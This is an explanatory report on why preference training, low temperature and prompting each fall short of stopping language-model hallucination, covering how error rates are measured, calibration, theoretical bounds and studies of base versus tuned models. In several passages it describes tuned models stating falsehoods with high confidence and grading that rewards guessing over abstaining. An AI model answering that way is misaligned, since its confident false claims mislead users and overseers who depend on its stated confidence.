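# Why RLHF, low temperature and prompting each fail on their own to stop language model hallucination

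## What counts as a hallucination, and when does a fix work?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A hallucination is a plausible statement by a language model that is false or that the model's source text does not support. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular models in May 2025 for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The models gave three different titles, with three different universities and the years 2002, 2005 and 2007. One of the titles, "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", sounds plausible, but all three titles were wrong, and the dissertation dates from 2001.

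Developers and users commonly try one of three remedies for hallucination. Developers can train the model on human preferences, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Anyone who controls the model's settings can lower its temperature, which makes its choice of words more predictable. The easiest remedy is a better prompt, such as one that tells the model not to guess. Each helps in some settings but is not enough by itself. Measuring how far each falls short requires a definition of hallucination and a way to count hallucinations, and researchers have not agreed on either.

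### False about the world, or unfaithful to a text

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey across fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent use of the word "hallucination". The main divide is between factuality, meaning agreement with the world, and faithfulness, meaning agreement with a supplied text.

"Hallucination" originally referred to output that was unfaithful to a source text. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), machine translation researchers first used the word for translations that had nothing to do with the original. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. As models became more capable and people asked them questions without supplying a document, the word came to mean a fluent falsehood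 about the world.

The same sentence can be a hallucination in one sense and not in the other. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. The reply contradicts the source, so it fails the standard for summarisation, but it is true and therefore meets the standard for general question answering. Liu and colleagues propose that every test specify what it takes as the truth, how much of that the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An answer then contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to that specified reference.

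Many papers call hallucinations "intrinsic" or "extrinsic", but they don't always use the labels in the same way, so plain words are safer. In the usage that Liu and colleagues describe, an extrinsic hallucination is a statement that nobody can verify from the source, though it may be true. Kalai and colleagues use the term for statements that contradict the training data or external reality. When a short question comes with no document attached, the main risk is a false statement about the world. Faithfulness matters once a system uses retrieval, which means fetching documents and placing them in the prompt.

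### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model assigns probabilities to text, which it handles in chunks called tokens (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). A token may be a whole word or part of one. For example, Kalai and colleagues note that a model may receive "DEEPSEEK" as D, EEP, SEE and K. This is one reason models can miscount letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in that word, which has one. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The temperature controls how random the choice is. The probabilities measure how likely each token is to come next, and nothing in the process checks whether the finished sentence is true.

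The first stage of training produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text, using a very large collection of it. Anthropic's glossary notes that such a model is not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. Developers therefore add supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. RLHF usually comes next. People compare answers, and developers then train the model to give the kind of answer people are predicted to prefer, usually using a second model to make those predictions.

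A related method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Another, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces human preference with an automatic check of correctness, which suits mathematics and programming. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces one family of models through base, SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order, which makes it possible to compare errors after each stage.

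This training happens before a user types anything, which leaves only the settings and the prompt to adjust. The prompt often includes a system prompt, a block of instructions that the operator of a service places before the user's message. An instruction such as "say so if you are unsure" typically goes there.

### Three outcomes and three denominators

When a factual question has a single correct answer, a model can get it right, get it wrong or abstain. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) presents a widely used test of 4,326 short questions that grades these outcomes as "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted". The grading is strict about hedged answers. An answer that names the right goalscorer but adds that another player may also have scored, "but I am not totally sure", counts as incorrect.

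Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, propose reserving the word "hallucination" for errors that a model delivers without suitable qualification. A model that hedged all its mistakes would have no hallucinations by this definition, though each mistake would still count as an error under SimpleQA's grading. From here on, a wrong answer counts as wrong with or without a hedge, and confidence is measured separately.

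The same results can give different hallucination rates, depending on the denominator. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, gets 50 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 20. Its 30 wrong answers are 30% of all questions, 37.5% of the 80 it attempted, and 60% of the 50 it did not get right. Published work uses all three measures.

Results from two OpenAI models show how much the choice of denominator matters. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports their scores on SimpleQA. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The table applies each denominator to both models.

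| Wrong answers as a share of | Worked example | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| all questions | 30% | 26% | 75% |
| attempted questions | 37.5% | 54% | 76% |
| questions not answered correctly | 60% | 33% | 99% |

Going from o4-mini to its successor cuts hallucination by about 65% on the first line, 28% on the second and 66% on the third. These differences are much of the reason to ask, as Liu and colleagues do, what a claim like "reduces hallucinations by 40%" measures. The choice of denominator can also reverse a ranking. If the imaginary model had taken the same test as gpt-5-thinking-mini, it would look worse on the first and third lines and better on the second.

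The last denominator causes the most confusion, because a prominent benchmark uses it. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines the hallucination rate as the number of incorrect answers divided by the total of incorrect, partly correct and abstained answers, leaving out correct ones. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate. The 81% applies to the 61% of questions that the model failed to get right, so it gave false answers to about 49% of all questions. One newsletter item, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, wrongly described the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It reported a model with 54% accuracy and 88% hallucination, which add up to 142% and so cannot both be shares of total answers.

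Artificial Analysis, the testing firm behind the benchmark, kept the same denominator in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version. The rate is a fair measure of what a model does when it lacks the answer, but it can rise even as a model improves. If the imaginary model learned enough to correctly answer the 20 questions it had declined, it would make as many false statements as before, but its rate would rise from 60% to 100%.

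Whatever the denominator, a raw count gives an untraceable citation the same weight as an invented treatment. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) found at least one hallucination in 449 of 500 answers to questions about orthodontics, but only 65 answers contained something that could alter a treatment decision. Across the five models, the first rate ranged from 73% to 100% and the second from 10% to 16%. The two orthodontists defined the severity tiers themselves. They also planted a fabricated element in 45 of their 100 questions, so the figures describe a stress test rather than everyday use.

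### Calibration and coverage

A model can abstain sensibly only if there is some sign of which answers are likely to be wrong. The usual candidate is the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct. Kalai and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast.

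Testers can measure a model's confidence in several ways, which can give different results. OpenAI describes asking the model to state a percentage, and asking the same question 100 times to see how often the same answer returns. Huang and colleagues use the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.90 and 0.97 scores about 0.953. To summarise calibration in one number, they sort answers into ten bins by confidence and measure the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. This average is called the expected calibration error, and a score of zero means perfect calibration.

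A high-confidence error, or "confident error", is a wrong answer with a confidence score of 0.95 or more. Ordinary scoring counts it the same as a wrong answer at 0.35, but a system that withholds low-confidence answers will stop the one at 0.35 and still give users the confident error.

Such a filter needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. Calibration alone does not provide this. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold. Discrimination is often measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Published values for realistic factual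 questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

Yona and colleagues simulated how many correct answers are lost across that range when a model abstains on its least confident answers. A well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71 had to discard 52% of its correct answers to bring the error rate among the remaining answers down to 5%. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. Real models will differ in the details, but the simulation shows why telling a model to abstain when unsure can make it withhold many correct answers.

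A model's coverage is the share of questions it answers, which is 80% in the worked example. An error rate means little without the coverage, because a model that always replies "I don't know" never makes an error. Such a model would get 0 on AA-Omniscience's main score, which adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. That would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested.

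Less extreme cases are harder to spot. Suppose that after some remedy, the model from the worked example answers only 40 questions, 30 of them correctly. Wrong answers have fallen from 30 to 10, and the error rate among attempted questions from 37.5% to 25%. But the operator could also have cut the original model to 40 answers by withholding the 40 with the lowest confidence. If that also leaves 30 right and 10 wrong, the remedy has only made the model more cautious. If it leaves 24 right and 16 wrong, the remedy has made the model better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Only a comparison at equal coverage can distinguish these two cases.

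For example, the newer of OpenAI's two models has an accuracy 2 percentage points lower than o4-mini's and an error rate 49 points lower. That may be an excellent tradeoff. But coverage also fell from 99% to 48%, and the figures don't show how o4-mini would have scored if someone had withheld the less confident half of its answers.

### The standard for a working fix

In this report, a fix works if it reduces wrong answers, keeps most of the right ones, and does both across models, subjects and wordings of the question. The first two conditions follow from the arithmetic above. Yona and colleagues similarly say that a new method should keep more correct answers than the old one at a fixed error rate. They also want researchers to check for side effects, because a model tuned to refuse obscure questions often avoids answering common ones too.

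A fix should work across subjects and wordings, because success in only one could be luck. In the first AA-Omniscience results, the leaders in the six subject areas came from three different companies, so a result in law may not carry over to medicine. A prompt that helps in one wording but not in a close paraphrase is unreliable. Tests before and after a fix also need to use the same questions. When Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, most models' scores dropped although the models had not changed.

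A remedy acts "alone" when it is the only change made, with no retrieval, no verifier (a separate step that checks a draft against evidence), and neither of the other two remedies. Pasting a reference document into the prompt counts as retrieval, not prompting. "Naive" applies only to RLHF, and means that the reward includes no check of truth and no credit for justified abstention. A developer can add either the check or the credit and still call the result RLHF, so evidence that naive RLHF fails does not show that RLHF with a better reward would also fail.

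## Why do language models state falsehoods at all?

Some of a model's falsehoods come from its training text, which contains many errors. But Kalai and colleagues proved that a base model should be expected to produce certain kinds of falsehood even if every sentence it learned from were true. Their proof compares writing with the easier task of telling valid statements from invalid ones.

### Writing is harder than checking

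A model can easily avoid errors by always abstaining or by reciting passages from an error-free training text. Neither makes a good model of language, which must match the probabilities of text in general. Pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, trains models to do this, and the proof concerns those that do it well.

Suppose every plausible text is either valid or an error, and that there are V valid texts and E errors. Kalai and colleagues set a yes-or-no test, "Is this text valid?", in which half the items are valid texts from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take the test, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to answer "valid" whenever that probability is above 1/E. The model's score on the test then puts a floor under its error rate as a writer:

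error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often training text exceeds the 1/E threshold and how often the model's own output does.

The factor of two comes from adding the test's two kinds of mistake. The test accepts an error as valid when the model gives that error a probability above 1/E. If it accepts a tenth of all errors, the model must produce those errors at least a tenth of the time. The test rejects valid text when the model gives that text a probability of 1/E or less. If it rejects a tenth of valid text, about a tenth of a calibrated model's output falls at or below this threshold. Valid texts in that tenth can account for at most V/E of the model's output, so the rest of the tenth must be errors. The model's error rate is therefore at least the sum of the test's two mistake rates, minus the corrections.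 Valid texts and errors each make up half the test, so that sum is twice the misclassification rate.

For questions, V is the largest number of valid replies to any question and E is the smallest number of wrong ones. A question about a birthday has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is about half a percentage point. If a calibrated model misclassifies 10% of birthday statements, it should give a wrong date at least about 19.5% of the time. The formula gives no useful bound for true-or-false questions, where V/E is at least 1. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple choice.

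Pretraining tends to keep δ small because, if the model gave too much or too little total probability to the texts above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would improve its fit to the training text.

### The singleton rate

The minimum error rate is highest for facts that follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other birthdays, so a model that has never seen the date can only guess or abstain. Kalai and colleagues estimate how common these unseen facts are from the singleton rate, the share of training examples that answer a question found nowhere else in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should err on at least about 20% of all birthday facts.

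The model may remember the singletons correctly, and the errors that the result predicts concern people missing from the training data. The result uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of a sample that appears only once approximates the chance that the next draw will be something new. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear once, about a fifth of further birthday statements would concern people whom the data never covered. A calibrated model produces dates for such people about as often as real text does, and nearly all of its dates are wrong.

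The full theorem subtracts further terms for chance and for the number of possible answers. In the 20% case, with perfect calibration, these terms lower the floor to about 18% with 100 million training examples and about 8% with one million. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can reduce its error rate to roughly the singleton rate, so with large datasets a model can get close to the floor. *Innovation* (2026) gives a similar account of an earlier version of the theorem, in which a calibrated model's hallucination rate roughly equals the "missing mass", the probability of facts absent from training.

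These results rest on strong assumptions. They assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and that there is only one way to write it. They also assume that the training text contains no errors and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training questions. For most of these assumptions, Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the assumption fails. The exception is the assumption that the model is calibrated, since a miscalibrated model's error rate can fall below the floor.

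In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They trained simple models that predict each item from the one before it on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration rose too, which is why 50% is compatible with the theorem.

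They then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. The experiments used these simple models and fine-tuned language models, so they support the idea that miscalibration reduces hallucination but do not show how large the effect would be when pretraining a large model.

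### Five causes of a false answer

The singleton result explains only errors about facts the model never learned. A false answer can also come from a falsehood in the training data, a wrong token picked at random during sampling, a false premise in the question, or a supplied text that the model ignores or misreads. A remedy for one of these causes may not help with another.

When a model lacks a fact, its answers often vary. Asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, all wrong. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied what happens as a model runs out of facts by giving models lists to complete, such as 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. Pythia-12B, an older open model, almost always began with correct items, then invented some, and finally repeated itself. Larger models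 in the same family repeated themselves less and invented more. Even when the prompt didn't demand 25 items, average repetitions per list fell from 16.4 to 9.7 from smaller to larger models, while inventions rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

A falsehood learned from the data can look different, because the model may repeat it consistently and with high confidence. Kalai and colleagues note that base models reproduce errors from their training text, and that later training reduces some of these, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) also lists conflicting sources and outdated information as data problems. Telling a model to abstain when unsure will not stop errors it makes with high confidence.

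Sampling can produce a wrong answer even when the right one is the most probable. Ivgi and colleagues give the example of a correct fact whose first token has a probability of 0.51. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, would choose it. Random sampling from the model's unadjusted probabilities would pick a different token 49% of the time. This is the cause that a lower temperature addresses most directly.

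A question can also presuppose something false. Ivgi and colleagues asked Pythia models to list 25 manga drawn by Haru Tanemura, a made-up name, and posed similar questions about other invented subjects. The models never abstained. Invented items accounted for about 15% of the output from models with under a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and over 30% from larger ones. No stored fact can answer such a question, so the model has to reject the premise.

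Finally, a model may get the answer wrong even when it is in the prompt. When a model miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", the user had supplied the word, so searching the web would not have helped. Kalai and colleagues attribute this error to the model being poorly suited to the task, and report that DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate reasoning, counts letters reliably by spelling the word first. In other cases the supplied text lacks the answer, and the model fills the gap from memory or guesswork instead of saying so.

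### Do models recognise what they don't know?

To abstain, a model needs some internal sign that it lacks the knowledge. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for one in Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler patterns, to find patterns that distinguished known subjects from unknown ones.

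Across all four kinds of subject, some patterns became active on real names and others on altered ones. For example, one became active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and on "Turquoise Submarine".

When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" pattern in the conversational version of Gemma 2 2B, it declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, as well as one about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the "known" pattern could make it invent details about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The researchers had found these patterns in the base model, which suggests that later training used an existing mechanism instead of creating a new one.

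A model can recognise a name without knowing the answer. In a separate test, Ferrando and colleagues looked for a pattern that distinguished a smaller Gemma model's right answers from its wrong ones. The best one had an AUROC of about 0.73, too low to filter out most wrong answers without losing many right ones.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a conversation, the model continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked it the same thing in a conversation, its reply was an apology that it could find no definitive record of him. The researchers traced the apology to "can't answer" features, internal patterns that seem to be active by default in any conversation. Features for familiar people and topics suppress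 these patterns, so a question about Michael Jordan gets the answer "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features while the model processed the question about Batkin, it named a seemingly random sport.

This mechanism can misfire when the model recognises a name but does not know the fact requested. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. When asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it said it could not confidently name a paper.

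These are selected cases from one model. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also needed strong interventions to change the model's behaviour, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

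A broader test suggests that models often have a signal that a question is unanswerable but still lean towards answering it. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models from five families. Some of the questions had no definitive answer, and others came with a text that lacked the information needed. Just before each model began to reply, the study compared its scores for the most likely token to start an answer and the most likely token to start an abstention. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with rates from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

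Nguyen and colleagues traced the problem to when different parts of a model act and how strongly. The parts that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, or stages of computation. Those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Strengthening them cut answers to unanswerable questions from about 30% to 20%, but raised abstentions on answerable ones from 32% to about 42%. A small classifier that read the same parts reduced abstentions on answerable questions to about 13% and raised the share of correct decisions by 12 percentage points. The models therefore held more information about what they could answer than their behaviour reflected. The study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, so it's unclear how far the same explanation applies to errors such as a wrong birthday.

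### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no training method or prompt can eliminate hallucination. They treat a model as a computable function, meaning one a program could carry out, and count it as hallucinating if it ever fails to match the correct output. They take any set of models that a program could list, such as one containing all current models, and list every possible question alongside it. They then define a "truth" that differs from the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second question, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong somewhere. A variation makes each model wrong on infinitely many questions. For any single computable model, the same method produces a truth that the model gets wrong, though another model may get it right.

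The proof is sound, but it defines the correct answers so that the models will get some wrong. It doesn't show that a model must be wrong about any particular birthday, or estimate how often users will see an error. Infinitely many failures can still be a tiny share of the questions people ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) states this position in its title. Xu and colleagues also accept that a model that never answers doesn't hallucinate, and that their main theorem does not apply to a model with access to external knowledge.

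Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They describe a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and work out 3 + 8. It never hallucinates because it says "I don't know" to everything else, though this means it answers very little.

The theorem allows such a system, because abstaining increases δ. Suppose a model says "I don't know" about every person missing from its training data. That answer will appear more often in its output than in real text. In the 20% example, this raises δ to about 20 percentage points, which lowers the floor to zero. The model is then miscalibrated as an imitation of text, but its confidence in the answers it does give can still match how often they are right.

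Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considers systems that may answer yes, no or abstain. In some areas of formal mathematics, any computable system of this kind that never answers falsely must abstain on some questions that the axioms settle. This limit doesn't apply to arithmetic with addition alone, for example, where a procedure can settle every question. It also doesn't explain why a model gives a wrong dissertation title, since the model could have said "I don't know". Whether a model does so depends largely on the training that follows pretraining, where right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing over abstaining.

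## Does RLHF reduce hallucination?

RLHF has reduced some kinds of hallucination, but the best-documented gains date from 2022, and models trained on human preferences are often more confident when they are wrong. Much of the evidence comes from comparing a base model with a finished chatbot, which mixes the effect of RLHF with that of the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that precedes it. The most useful studies therefore also test the model after SFT but before RLHF.

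### Early gains with InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT was an early test of RLHF on a large general-purpose model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3, a base model, on answers written by hired labellers, then applied RLHF using the labellers' rankings of further answers. On tasks such as summarisation, where the output should contain only information from the supplied text, the hallucination rate was 41% for GPT-3 and 21% for InstructGPT.

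However, SFT accounts for all of this gain. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the announcement of these models, gives rates of 41% for GPT-3, 8% for the SFT-only model and 17% for InstructGPT. The paper gives a different rate for InstructGPT, but both figures are more than twice the SFT model's. RLHF therefore seems to have brought back some of the hallucinations that SFT had removed.

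Labellers nevertheless preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of its SFT counterpart about 73% of the time. The SFT model may also have invented less because it wrote less. In a separate test of toxic language, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it gave very short or degenerate responses. The published rates can't show whether this explains the difference, because they don't measure how much correct information each model supplied.

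RLHF does better on common misconceptions. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, that invite popular falsehoods. Its graders check whether an answer is true and whether it is informative, since "I have no comment" is true but useless. The table shows the automatic scores for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters each.

| Model | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
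|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 25% | 3% | 72% |
| SFT only | 27% | 24% | 49% |
| InstructGPT | 69% | 2% | 29% |

SFT reduced false answers mostly by replacing them with uninformative ones. RLHF reduced false answers further and more than doubled the share of answers that were both true and informative. But the gain didn't hold at 1.3 billion parameters, where InstructGPT's share was only 2 percentage points above the SFT model's and human graders rated InstructGPT slightly below GPT-3.

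OpenAI told the labellers who helped train InstructGPT with RLHF to reward humility about uncertain answers, but the model still often accepted false premises. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that "some experts believe" a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few questions with false premises.

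By contrast, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) reported that the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning failed to make models more factual and often led them to state more falsehoods. They found that both stages contributed.

### GPT-4 became less calibrated

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also credits post-training, the stages after pretraining, with better scores on measures of factuality. But it attributes the model's exam performance mainly to pretraining. On multiple-choice exam questions, the base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average.

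The model's confidence was less reliable after post-training. OpenAI measured this on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, using the probability the model gave to each option. The expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. An operator deciding which answers to withhold could therefore rely less on these probabilities after RLHF, although the model had about as much knowledge as before.

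Multiple-choice questions are a limited test of hallucination because the model picks from supplied answers instead of writing its own. OpenAI also published few details of how it trained GPT-4, which makes it hard to attribute the change to a particular part of the process.

### Confident errors in five pairs of models

Huang and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 22,267 open-ended questions. Of these, 12,509 came from PopQA, which is built from the Wikidata database and covers many obscure subjects, and 9,758 were trivia questions from TriviaQA. They used greedy decoding throughout, so random sampling cannot explain the differences between versions.

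The tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as their base versions. An error counted as confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. These errors included claims that Guillermo del Toro directed *Star Wars* and that Ian Fleming wrote *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*. The last two columns, calculated from the study's counts, show the share of confident answers that were wrong.

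| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Increase | Share wrong, base | Share wrong, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14 times | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35 times | 3% | 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 16 times | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10 times | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 20 times | 4% | 23% |

If an operator showed users only answers with a confidence of 0.95 or more, 3% to 4% of those answers would be wrong with the base models and 11% to 26% with the tuned models.

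The tuned models also gave many more correct answers with high confidence, so this filter would let more of their answers through. For Mistral-7B, the number of confident answers rose from about 2,500 to about 5,500 after tuning. Comparing the models at equal coverage would require a higher threshold for the tuned model. Huang and colleagues partly did this by withholding the least confident 30% of the tuned model's confident answers. Of the roughly 3,900 that remained, 21% were wrong. That is still more answers than the base model would show, but the error rate is about five times the base model's, and a somewhat stricter threshold seems unlikely to close the gap.

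Confident errors still made up only 5% to 16% of the tuned models' wrong answers, and the rest fell below the threshold. Confident errors were most common for moderately obscure subjects, with 10 to 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month. The increase therefore matters most to systems that use the model's probabilities to catch mistakes. Someone who reads every answer without seeing the probabilities would care more about the total number of errors.

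The standard prompt limited answers to the name of the person, place or thing, with no "I don't know" option. The main results therefore don't show whether tuning made the models better at abstaining when a user allows it.

### Is the chat format responsible?

Tuned models normally receive a question inside a chat template, while base models get plain text. The template marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. It might itself make a model more confident, so Huang and colleagues tested three tuned models with and without it. One of them was LLaMA-3-8B; the main comparison used the later LLaMA-3.1-8B instead.

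| Model | Base | Tuned, with template | Tuned, without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Even without the template, the tuned models made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. But removing the template eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral-7B, two-thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for LLaMA-3-8B. Huang and colleagues conclude that parameter changes account for most of the overconfidence, but their counts don't support such a strong claim.

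The base models' prompts also included an instruction to answer concisely and two solved examples, one about the author of *1984* and one about the capital of France. The tuned models without a template received only the question, with a space for the answer. Solved examples can change how a model answers and how confident it is, so this test doesn't fully isolate the effect of the parameters. A cleaner test would give both models the same text.

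### Errors after each stage of training

Huang and colleagues used Tülu 3 to see which stages of training matter, because the developers of this family of models, based on LLaMA-3.1-8B, released a version from each stage. On the same 22,267 questions, the base model made 63 confident errors. The number rose to 258 after SFT, 621 after direct preference optimisation (DPO) and 852 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

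DPO, the stage that trains on preferences, added 363 of the 789 extra errors, or 46%, the most of any stage. SFT added 25% and RLVR 29%, so together they added more than half. Confident correct answers also became more common, but the share of confident answers that were wrong still rose from 4% in the base model to 8% after SFT, 12% after DPO and 13% after RLVR.

The final increase occurred even though RLVR rewards answers that pass an automatic check of correctness, so this reward evidently did not prevent confident errors on these factual questions. Checking factual answers might still work, since the checks used in RLVR may cover quite different tasks.

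In a second family, based on Mistral-7B, confident errors fell from 186 in the base model to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. The drop after SFT came more from longer answers than from greater caution. The SFT model tended to answer in full sentences of about 11 tokens, while the base model used about three. A sentence contains ordinary words that the model could easily have replaced with others, and these less certain words lower the answer's average probability. Confident correct answers almost disappeared after SFT as well. With the confidence threshold lowered to 0.80, the SFT model made 1,473 confident errors, slightly more than the base model's 1,341.

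The fifty-fold jump between SFT and DPO is therefore misleading. Compared with the base model, the DPO version made about 3.5 times as many confident errors, and its answers were longer still. Huang and colleagues avoided the length problem by measuring only the entropy of each answer's first token, which is how widely the model spread its probability over the possible choices. Entropy fell at every stage in both families. In the Mistral family it fell from 3.1 in the base model to 2.0 after SFT and 0.7 after DPO, so both stages concentrated the model's probability on fewer first tokens.

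*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares a similar sequence of Mistral-7B models using a different measure of confidence, based on the meaning of an answer instead of its exact wording. The base and SFT models were better calibrated than the model that had also undergone DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. This makes it less likely that the effect of preference training is just a result of how Huang and colleagues scored confidence. But both studies used DPO, so they are only indirect evidence about RLHF with a separate reward model.

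### How reliable are the counts?

Huang and colleagues used software to compare each answer with a list of accepted names. This can mark a correct answer wrong if it uses an unlisted nickname or gives "Woodstock" instead of "Blenheim Palace" as Winston Churchill's birthplace. To check for this, two annotators reviewed 500 of the tuned models' confident errors, without knowing which model had produced them, and confirmed that 493 were false. This is good evidence that the confident errors are real, although the annotators didn't check the answers that the software marked correct.

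A more serious problem is that the paper's tables are inconsistent. For Qwen3-8B, confident errors rise 35-fold in the main comparison, from 50 to 1,768, but only tenfold in the chat-template test, from 92 to 924. For Mistral-7B, the increase is smaller in the main comparison (14-fold) than in the template test (26-fold).

The tables are even inconsistent about whether tuning made the models more accurate. Accuracy fell in all five pairs in the main comparison, but rose in every pair included in a breakdown by question set. Mistral-7B's accuracy dropped from 52% to 42% in the main comparison, while the breakdown implies a rise from about 36% to 48%. We therefore can't tell from this study whether tuning increased or reduced the total number of wrong answers.

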